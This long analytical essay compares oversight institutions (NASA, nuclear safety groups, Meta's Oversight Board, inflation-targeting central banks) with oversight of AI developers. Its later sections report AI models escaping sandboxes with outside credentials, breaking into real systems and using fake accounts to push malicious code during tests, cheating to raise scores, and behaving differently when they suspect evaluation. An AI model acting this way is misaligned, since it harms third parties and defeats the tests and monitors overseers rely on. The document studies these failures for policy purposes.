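NASA's new arrangement faced a public test in June 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that the shuttle Discovery shouldn't fly until NASA had redesigned another area of foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that a damaged shuttle's crew could shelter at the space station, and that a delay would force later flights closer together. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision because the foam endangered the vehicle more than the crew. Discovery flew safely in July.

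The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since risky launches usually succeed too. But the decision process was clearly better than in 2003. The objections reached the person in charge, everyone could see who had overruled whom and why, and both objectors kept their jobs.

### Safety engineers at nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission required each new plant to have an independent safety engineering group of at least five full-time engineers. They worked at the plant but had to report to a senior technical official elsewhere in the company who was outside the chain of command for producing power. They studied mistakes at their own plant and others, and recommended improvements.

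The rules kept these engineers out of routine approvals, presumably so that they wouldn't share responsibility for the decisions they reviewed. This is nearly the reverse of giving a safety committee a veto. The groups had time, technical knowledge and daily access to the plant, but they relied on others to act on their advice.

No good study isolates the effect of the independent safety groups at American nuclear plants. The plants became more reliable in the two decades after the groups were created, but over the same period operators also got better training and control rooms, and the industry founded its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The regulator later let some plants move the groups' work into other departments, which suggests that it cared more about the work than about having a separate group do it.

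*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the nuclear industry's inspectorate criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The regulator shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The inspectorate then gave the company's directors a blunt assessment of their managers, and the top executives soon left. The same criticism had much more effect once the plant was losing money every day.

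### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer's review body, because a technology company created it voluntarily and no regulator backs it. The board makes binding rulings on individual posts and can recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations within 60 days but does not have to adopt them.

The board publishes unusually good figures on its own influence. It had made 317 recommendations by August 2025, and the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) sorts them by what Meta had done:

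| What Meta had done | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence that it had fully complied | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence that it had partly complied | 47 | 15% |
| Reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Said it had complied or already did so, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Declined, left out or reframed the recommendation | 72 | 23% |

The report's headline figure is that 74% of recommendations were complete, in progress or, according to Meta, things it already did. Meta had fully or partly adopted about a third by the stricter test of published evidence. Some of the rest may take longer.

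Some changes affected many people. Meta used to remove more posts for the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", than for any other word. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Oversight Board's advice, the number of widely seen posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. War and politics in the Middle East could explain part of the rise, but the old rule had clearly suppressed much ordinary speech.

Meta's Oversight Board had the least influence when the company most wanted to change its policies. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that the board's co-chair said the decision came as a surprise. More than 250 campaigners and organisations called on the board's members to resign, but they stayed, and in April they publicly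 criticised the changes as hasty. Meta had promised to obey rulings on individual posts and to answer recommendations, so it could make its largest change in years without breaking either promise.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes. Meta (2022) put in $150 million for three years. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for another three, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to fund the board through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) reports that Meta has told members it may pay nothing after that. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. Because the trust needs new money every few years, members still have to consider whether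 Meta will renew their funding.

So far this hasn't made the board timid. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly removing the Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election. It added that Meta still hadn't published measures of how well it protects elections, which the board had requested more than three years earlier, in June 2023, after Brazil's 2022 vote. If a safety committee had only this power and waited as long for an answer, several generations of models would come out in the meantime.

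Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), recommend in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI developers create similar bodies with irrevocable funding, staggered terms and published reasons for their decisions. They admit that their own board is far from perfect. These measures would make an overseer hard to punish, but Meta's experience suggests that the range of decisions it controls matters just as much.

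### Good overseers or careful firms?

Overseers seem to do more good when they report to someone who isn't responsible for profit or the schedule, as at the banks in Aebi's study and on the Navy's submarines. Banks that pay their overseers well relative to other executives tend to make better loans, perhaps because the pay attracts capable people or because colleagues take a well-paid overseer more seriously. Going by the Boeing panel's findings, it also matters who sets the pay. If an overseer's salary depends on the project manager, a high salary may make the overseer more afraid to object.

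The case histories most consistently support outside enforcement. Peach Bottom's managers ignored criticism until the regulator shut the plant, and Boeing lost authority that it wanted back. Meta's Oversight Board has no outside enforcer, and Meta bypassed it. But investigators write case histories mostly about disasters, and they rarely examine firms where an overseer without outside support prevented one.

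Selection could explain a large part of the statistical evidence. The bank studies that found benefits looked at overseers whom banks had chosen for themselves, while the study of overseers required by law found none. This could be because careful firms appoint strong overseers who have little effect, or because strong overseers work and the law produced weak ones. With 14 banks in one group and four in the other, the data can't separate these explanations.

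Selection can also hide the benefit of oversight. NASA and the nuclear industry strengthened their overseers after accidents, so in a simple comparison, strong oversight would be associated with a history of accidents. Likewise, an AI developer that creates a powerful committee after a serious breach might still have more incidents than a rival that never needed one, even if the committee prevents half of the incidents that would otherwise occur.

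The same difficulty will affect any comparison between today's AI developers. Anthropic's founders gave a trust power over their board because they were already worried about AI. If the company has fewer accidents than its rivals, the founders' caution could explain both the trust and the good record.

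## What makes inflation a workable target?

Inflation is a workable target because anyone can look up last month's rate, whereas it is hard to tell whether an AI safety committee has prevented anything. A government can use the inflation rate to correct a central banker's incentives, and then it no longer needs to find someone unusually cautious for the job.

### Charging for inflation

Rogoff's conservative central banker keeps inflation down but lets employment fall too far in a bad year. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that the government can avoid this drawback by appointing someone who shares society's values and charging her for each unit of inflation.

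In the earlier model, society's loss was π² + λ(π − πᵉ + u − k)². The central banker now minimises that loss plus a charge t on inflation:

π² + λ(π − πᵉ + u − k)² + tπ

Setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives 2π + 2λ(π − πᵉ + u − k) + t = 0, and therefore

π = (λ(πᵉ + k − u) − t/2)/(1 + λ)

Since u averages zero, the public's forecast must satisfy πᵉ = λk − t/2. A charge of t = 2λk brings that forecast to zero. The central banker then chooses π = −λu/(1 + λ), which is society's preferred response to the shock, without the inflation bias.

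With λ = 1 and k = 1, the right charge is 2, and inflation is −u/2. If σ² = 4, the square of inflation averages 1. Employment misses society's goal by u/2 − 1, and the square of that averages 2. The expected loss is therefore 3.

| Central banker | Cost of inflation bias | Standing disappointment | Cost of shocks | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's values, no charge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
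| Cautious (c = 2), no charge | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.22 | 3.47 |
| Society's values, charge of 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Cautious (c = 2), charge of 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.22 | 3.22 |

Once the charge is in place, a cautious appointee only makes the response to shocks worse, because the charge has already removed the bias. After a bad shock of −2, the central banker with society's values and a charge lets inflation rise to 1 and limits the fall in employment to 1. Both results are better than the cautious appointee achieved without a charge.

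The charge works because the temptation to add inflation is the same in good years and bad. Whatever the shock, a central banker who has responded to it optimally could still gain by adding a little more inflation, at a rate of 2 per unit, and the charge exactly cancels that gain. Robert Hall, an economist who commented on Debelle and Fischer's paper, compared conservative central bankers to tough judges, who might convict the innocent. He thought it better to appoint someone with ordinary values and penalise inflation.

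The government has to know how large the temptation is, and the central banker has to weigh jobs against inflation as society does. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), Walsh warned that a central banker who cared only about inflation would need a more complicated contract. He also doubted that governments could easily make a central banker's rewards depend so heavily on one number.

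A government's threat to fire the central banker if inflation exceeds a critical level can have the same effect as a charge. The government may privately welcome this year's extra jobs, but it has a reason to carry out the threat because it wants low inflation next year and can find a replacement.

McCallum's objection that contracts only relocate the commitment problem still applies. Walsh answered that a government usually finds it harder to change an institution than a policy, especially if it must change the institution publicly. That makes breaking the contract harder but not impossible.

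### Aiming below what society wants

A government can get the same result without charging anyone if it gives the central bank an inflation target lower than the rate society wants, as Svensson (1997) proposed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*.

Suppose society wants 2% inflation and the bias is one percentage point. If the government sets a target of 1%, the bank is still tempted to overshoot by a point, so inflation averages 2%. The model measures inflation relative to society's preferred rate, so the bank now minimises (π + 1)² instead of π². This expands to π² + 2π + 1, which is the original π² plus Walsh's charge of 2 per unit of inflation and a constant, so the expected loss is again 3.

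A central bank that misses its target by a percentage point every year may look incompetent. In the 1995 working paper, Svensson accepted that inflation might exceed such targets on average and that people might not fully believe them, but he thought they were much easier to introduce than contracts. He also found that if job losses persist from one year to the next, the temptation to inflate changes with the state of the economy, so a fixed target or a fixed contract charge removes only the average bias.

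*Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* found that Walsh's charge does better than a target when the government is unsure of the central banker's values, because that uncertainty makes inflation vary more under a target. The example gives some idea why. A central banker with c = 2 cares twice as much about hitting the 1% target, so inflation averages 1.5%. Under the charge, it would average 2% whatever her weight on inflation.

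An even simpler solution is to tell the bank to aim for the ordinary level of employment. The temptation k then drops out of its objective, the bias disappears, and the target can equal the inflation rate society wants. But if the bank keeps trying to create extra jobs, setting the target at that rate removes none of the bias.

### Who chooses the goal

Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it can choose its final aims, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue its aims, such as when to raise interest rates. A bank required to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither. In 1994, when they wrote, New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, while the Federal Reserve's vague mandate also gave it considerable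 goal independence.

One argument for having elected governments set the goal is that a central bank that answers to nobody is likely to become too conservative. Walsh reaches the same conclusion from Rogoff's argument that society gains by appointing a central banker more conservative than itself. By the same reasoning, that central banker would gain by handing over to someone even more conservative. In Walsh's model, a central banker who can choose her own goal ends up giving no weight to unemployment, however much society cares about it.

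The evidence for clear goals is modest. Across 17 industrialised countries, Debelle and Fischer found that inflation was about 4.3 percentage points lower where the law required the central bank to pursue monetary stability. The difference fell to about 2.3 points, with a wide margin of error, once they allowed for the bank's power to set its own interest rate and refuse to finance the government.

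A legislature could likewise decide how much accident risk from AI is acceptable and leave a safety review body to judge which models exceed it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also has some goal independence, since it can stop a model that meets the company's own thresholds.

### New Zealand's agreement

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 came close to putting Walsh's theory into practice. It made price stability the only objective of monetary policy. The finance minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank agreed on a written target and published it. The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target, and the government could dismiss him if he failed. Te Ara's *Legislating for independence* adds that the government could override the agreement in extreme circumstances.

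The first agreement, printed in New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), called for inflation between 0 and 2% by the year ending December 1992. It also listed the events that would reopen the target: a large change in sales taxes, a significant change in import or export prices, or a crisis such as a natural disaster or an outbreak of livestock disease. Higher wages and profit margins did not count. Rogoff had doubted that legislators could write good exceptions into a law, but this list only had to last until the governor's term ended in August 1993.

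The agreement also dealt with a flaw in the consumer price index. New Zealand's index included mortgage costs, so when the bank raised interest rates to fight inflation, measured inflation at first went up. The agreement kept the official index but required the bank to publish an alternative that outsiders could verify.

Inflation averaged over 12% between 1973 and 1985. *Accountability in Practice* (Walsh, 1996) puts the average between 1992 and 1994 at 1.35%. The Act may not have caused all of this fall, because the country had already become more determined to reduce inflation. The public's expectations of inflation also seemed to fall only after inflation did, although one study found that they moved closer to the bank's forecasts once the Act passed.

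As inflation rose above 2% in late 1994, the bank began to emphasise its own "underlying" measure, which was lower. Walsh at first suspected that the bank was escaping accountability, but later concluded that it had kept its credibility, largely because it had already met the target on the official index for several years. Even the underlying figure reached 2.1% in the year to March 1996. The finance minister demanded an explanation, and the bank's directors wrote publicly that they regretted the breach but it did not call the governor's job into question.

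Later that year a new agreement widened the range to between 0 and 3%. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement* says the change gave the bank more flexibility to manage trade-offs. That may well be right, but Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, had identified renegotiation as the weakness. A government that can renegotiate the target has a reason to set the limit too high, so some of the bias remains.

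New Zealand has since changed the goal itself more than once. In 2018 it added support for maximum sustainable employment, and in December 2023 it made price stability the sole economic objective again. The target is now 1 to 3%, with a focus on 2%, and a committee makes the decisions instead of the governor.

### The Bank of England's open letter

Britain also separates the goal from the means. The Treasury must define price stability at least once a year, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to achieve it. ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the finance minister, John Healey, confirmed a 2% target for annual consumer price inflation. The target is symmetric, so inflation of 1% is treated as seriously as inflation of 3%.

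If inflation moves more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists what the letter must cover: why inflation moved, what the committee is doing about it, how long inflation will take to return to target, and how the committee has traded off inflation against output. If inflation is still more than one point from the target after three months, the governor must write again.

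Bailey (2026), the current governor, wrote one of these letters on 30 April, after inflation reached 3.3% in March. He blamed much of the rise on fuel prices, which had jumped because of war in the Middle East, and said the committee had kept its interest rate at 3.75% while it watched for wider effects. Even readers who disagreed with that decision could see what the committee had decided and why.

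The letter is a much weaker penalty than dismissal. Walsh's charge grows with every unit of inflation, but the governor owes no letter at 2.9% and the same kind of letter at 3.1% as at 11%, although the public criticism is presumably worse at 11%.

### Six useful properties

These arrangements depend on certain features of inflation:

| Property | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| An agreed definition | The bank and the government can't argue afterwards about what the target meant |
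| Measurement by an outside statistical office | The bank doesn't grade its own work |
| Frequent publication | People can notice a problem within months |
| Some control by the bank, with a known lag | A miss reflects partly on the bank, and people know which decisions to examine |
| Harm from error in both directions | The bank can't protect itself by always erring on the same side |
| Difficulty of faking | Households and firms see many of the prices themselves |

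Britain's rule counts inflation that is too low as a failure, as well as inflation that is too high. Otherwise, a nervous governor could keep interest rates too high for years without having to explain the lost jobs. Prices rose by only 0.2% in the year to August 2020, which also required a letter, according to HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2020).

An outside statistical office can still make mistakes. HM Treasury (2025) noted that Britain's office overstated April 2025 inflation by 0.1 percentage points because of an error in its vehicle tax data. The correct figure would still have required a letter. A government can also change the figure without falsifying it, by cutting a tax or subsidising energy bills.

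### The overshoot of 2021 to 2023

British inflation rose from 2.0% in July 2021 to 3.2% in August. The Bank of England forecast only a temporary further rise, according to HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2021). Inflation reached 10.1% the following July (HM Treasury, 2022) and peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. It was still 6.7% in August 2023 (HM Treasury, 2023). Bailey, the Bank's governor when the overshoot began, remained in office.

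Nobody could dispute that the bank had missed its target, or by how much. It was harder to judge whether the bank was to blame, because the inflation rate doesn't separate the effects of bad luck from those of bad policy. The pandemic had disrupted supplies, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, which no central bank can control. But the bank might have limited the damage by raising interest rates earlier.

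Inflation figures also lag policy. Walsh pointed out that a breach of the target reflects monetary policy from a year or more earlier, so it is little help in judging whether current policy is right. Svensson's *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1996) proposed judging a central bank by its inflation forecasts instead, because they respond to current decisions. But in 2021 the forecast was misleading because it made the rise in inflation look temporary. Private forecasts offer a check on a bank that deliberately skews its own, though private forecasters can make the same honest mistake.

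UK inflation exceeded 2% in all but three months of the five years to September 2026, according to The Standard's *BoE's Bailey says high energy prices make it harder to leave rates*. If the target is symmetric and luck is ordinary, inflation should fall below 2% more often than that. The record might therefore reflect the bias that Kydland and Prescott warned about. But one large shock can keep inflation high for many months, so those five years contain far fewer than 60 independent tests of the Bank of England.

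## Can any measure of AI safety serve as such a target?

No current measure of AI safety could serve as a target for an overseer the way the inflation rate does for a central banker. The obvious candidates all lack some property that makes inflation usable.

| Candidate measure | Main attraction | Why it makes a poor target |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | It counts real events | The count depends on how hard the firm looks, and disasters are too rare to count |
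| Rate of misbehaviour in tests | It is precise and available for every model | The firm usually chooses the test, and the model may recognise it |
| Dangerous-capability threshold | It calls for action before any harm occurs | The line is hard to define and keeps moving |
| Estimated probability of catastrophe | It concerns the harm people fear most | Experts' estimates differ many times over, and nobody can check them |
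| Completion of required procedures | Outsiders can check it every month | A firm can follow every step and still miss the danger |

These measures also don't penalize excessive caution. Britain's target treats inflation that is too low as a failure, but a safety committee could do well on most of these measures by rejecting every model. An overseer whose pay depended on such a score would have a reason to behave like the zealot in Rogoff's economic model. Whoever set the target could add a penalty for delaying useful models, but they would need the firm's own estimate of what those models were worth.

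### Counting incidents

In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

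The incident count rose by a third because Anthropic searched more thoroughly. A developer that did not search would have reported no incidents, so a target based on incident counts would penalize the most diligent firms. California's attorney general took his figure of 80 incidents from OpenAI's own reports, so a less candid rival could appear safer than OpenAI even if it were not.

Public counts of AI incidents have a similar problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), records that a company published a risk report. If an overseer had to keep the number of entries down, the easiest way would be for the company to publish less.

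An outside body could produce a better count by drawing a random sample of each developer's transcripts every month and applying the same definition of failure to all of them, much as statisticians survey prices. The counts would then be comparable between firms, but they would still mostly measure small failures, whose link with catastrophe is uncertain.

### Test scores and suspicious models

Rates of misbehaviour in tests look most like an inflation figure. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). With so many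 scenarios, chance can't explain a fall of that size.

A committee could easily turn this into a target, for example by refusing any model that scores above 5%. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

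The two figures come from different tests, but suppose the 96% also applied to Anthropic's scenarios. A model that never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, but left it 78% of the time otherwise, would score 3.1%. A model that left it 3.1% of the time regardless of what it suspected would get the same score, though it would be far safer in real use.

The first model is an extreme case. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found a smaller difference. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. If suspicion caused that difference, raising the share of episodes in which the model suspected a test from 10% to 90% would cut the measured rate of unsafe behavior from 37.5% to 25.5%, even though the model would be just as dangerous when it thought a task was real. However, *SayDo* found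 no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to finish pouring a liquid, and poured.

Suspicion that a situation is simulated can even make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm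 real people.

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it said its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. An overseer who relied on that score would have had little warning of what happened in July. Even if she had known that the model often suspected it was being tested, she couldn't have told from that whether to adjust the score up or down.

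XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the recreated exercise, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this. Anthropic has tried to measure that awareness from the model's internal activity. In its audits, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. On LessWrong, cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company offers almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

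Using the score as a target would probably make things worse. A developer that trains its model to score below 5% can succeed by making the model more careful or by making it better at recognising tests. The second could happen unintentionally.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers altered a model's internal activity, which weakened its awareness of tests and made it behave more as it would in real use. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Declining was honest, but it would have left a committee with a numerical target without a figure to compare against it.

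The score also depends on what the testers count. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that recent Claude models reached outside a weakened sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then took misaligned actions far less often than earlier models did. A firm could count every exit or only those followed by misaligned actions, and report very different results from the same transcripts.

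A single measure would also have to combine different kinds of misbehaviour. A tracker from the security company Gray Swan has 17 criteria, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. In the tracker's test of cheating to raise a score, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models were among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. Statisticians weight prices by how much households spend on each item, but nobody has an equivalent way to weigh cheating against obeying an attacker.

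### When a measure becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Governments had noticed that the money supply moved with spending and prices. When they tried to steer the economy by limiting one kind of money, banks and their customers switched to other kinds, and the relationship weakened. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

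Repeated testing can let a dangerous model through even if everyone is honest. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test. If the firm slightly adjusts the model after each failure and tests it again, the chance that at least one of ten equally dangerous versions passes is 89%, assuming the results are independent.

Banks can have a financial reason to under-report their risk. Regulators have let large banks use their own models to estimate a trading loss that they should exceed on only one day in 100, or two or three trading days a year, and a higher estimate means that the bank needs more capital. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks' losses exceeded their reported figures more often after their capital had fallen, when a high estimate would have caused them the most trouble. Under-reporting was especially common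 when the whole financial system was under strain.

Researchers could detect this because banks record trading gains and losses every day. If an AI developer understated a 1% risk of catastrophe, there would probably be no evidence against its estimate for many years.

A safety score can also improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. Richard Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), combined models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. A test of truthfulness, for example, may partly reward a model for knowing more facts. An overseer judged on such a benchmark would get credit whenever the firm built a more capable model.

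Ren and other researchers followed this in 2025 with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. So researchers can build safety tests that don't simply track capability, although a more capable model may still be better at recognising when it is being tested.

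Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, why even an accurate measure can do harm. In their model, an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose the employee is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides it, so she divides it as the employer asks. If the employer then pays a bonus for the measured task, she moves her time to that task. When the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer does best to pay no bonus at all.

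For example, suppose a safety team divides 100 hours a week between known tests and the search for unknown dangers. Suppose also that the protection from each task equals the square root of the hours spent on it, because the team deals with the easiest problems first. An even split gives about 14 units of protection, while spending all 100 hours on known tests gives only 10. If a bonus led the team to work only on known tests, it would need 200 hours a week to provide as much protection as the even split.

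Something similar happened at Anthropic, though no bonus was involved. Its first safety policy required comprehensive tests every three months. According to the policy's change log, this forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods, so in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people. The staff who keep a developer's monitors running could receive part of their pay based on results, while the members of its safety committee receive a flat fee.

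### Thresholds and procedures

Anthropic made a bigger change in October 2024, when it stopped relying on predefined tests to decide whether a model had reached a dangerous capability. It instead required an argument that the model was far enough below the threshold. According to the change log, predefined tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

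These are good reasons, but the change made the policy harder to enforce. Anyone can compare a test result with a threshold set a year earlier, but under the new approach, the staff who argue that a model is safe also choose much of the evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi gives an example from a biology exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model was still below its next biology threshold, and thezvi wanted to know what number would have crossed it.

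A numerical threshold still leaves room for argument. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, where AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the increase. According to thezvi, the central estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. The day after the release, it updated its prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

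The company had also limited Mythos 5.2's gains in some research skills that could speed up AI development, according to Help Net Security. thezvi thinks it may have done this partly to stay below two. If so, the threshold did some good by leading the firm to hold back a capability that worried it. But with such a wide range of error, a firm could also stay below the threshold by choosing a convenient estimate, without lying.

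Anthropic also revised the definition of this threshold in April and July 2026, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. The best task-based tests of automated AI research, which are used to assess the threshold, had become too easy by August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

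Required procedures are easier to check than capabilities. An auditor can confirm that monitors were on during every dangerous test, and the model can't change that result even if it suspects it is being evaluated. An audit against such a target would have caught a failure at Anthropic, which ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap apparently went unnoticed for eleven months.

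But a monitor that is turned on may still miss important problems. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, and the policy specifies that this review will not judge the outcomes. Full compliance with the procedures is worth requiring as a minimum, but if it were the overseer's only goal, she would have little reason to ask whether the procedures worked.

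### Why quiet years prove little

Anthropic expresses its overall estimates of risk in words. In February, its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from AI sabotage as "very low but not negligible". In August, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Such a rating is candid, but it combines the size of a risk with doubt about the estimate, so an overseer could miss a target of "very low" even if the danger had not increased.

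Numerical estimates would be clearer but no easier to verify. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38%. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

Experience can't settle such a disagreement quickly. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. If the risk is 1 in 100, the chance is still about 90%. An outsider who at first considered the two risks equally likely would, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only about 52% confident that the lower one was correct. It would take roughly 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was no higher than 1 in 1,000.

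Near misses supply more data. Since 1979, America's nuclear regulator has studied events that could have led to a damaged reactor core and estimated how close each one came. If an AI developer had 20 serious escapes a year, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be about 2%. Careful monitoring could supply the number of escapes, but the chance of each becoming a catastrophe would still be a judgement, and changing it to 1 in 10,000 would cut the estimated risk to 0.2%.

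### The case for numbers

Other industries set numerical goals for events that are just as rare. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986, including one that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. In practice the regulator uses a simpler benchmark of no more than about one core-damage accident per reactor every 10,000 years.

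Aircraft designers work to a standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for each kind of failure. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had occurred about once in a million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed there were about 100 ways in which those systems could cause a disaster, so they set the limit for each at one in a billion hours.

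Nobody can watch a single reactor for 10,000 years, so engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and switch fails, and then calculate which combinations would cause an accident. This shows them where another safeguard would help most, even if their estimate of the overall accident rate is wrong. It also makes them state their assumptions. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but investigators could find that assumption and compare it with the simulator test.

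The totals can be badly wrong. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had five well-known meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although many of those reactors were old designs that didn't have to meet the American goal.

A common mistake is to treat safeguards as independent. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. But if 5% of failures disable both pumps, both will fail about once in 20,000 attempts. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors. AI safeguards could fail together for a similar reason, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may also be good at avoiding monitors. Developers have no long record of how AI models fail,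 so they can't yet estimate how often safeguards would fail together.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung weighed these arguments in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that level to help set capability thresholds. Companies should then base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They also thought that regulators should eventually define the acceptable level of risk, in which case the overseer would decide only how to stay within it.

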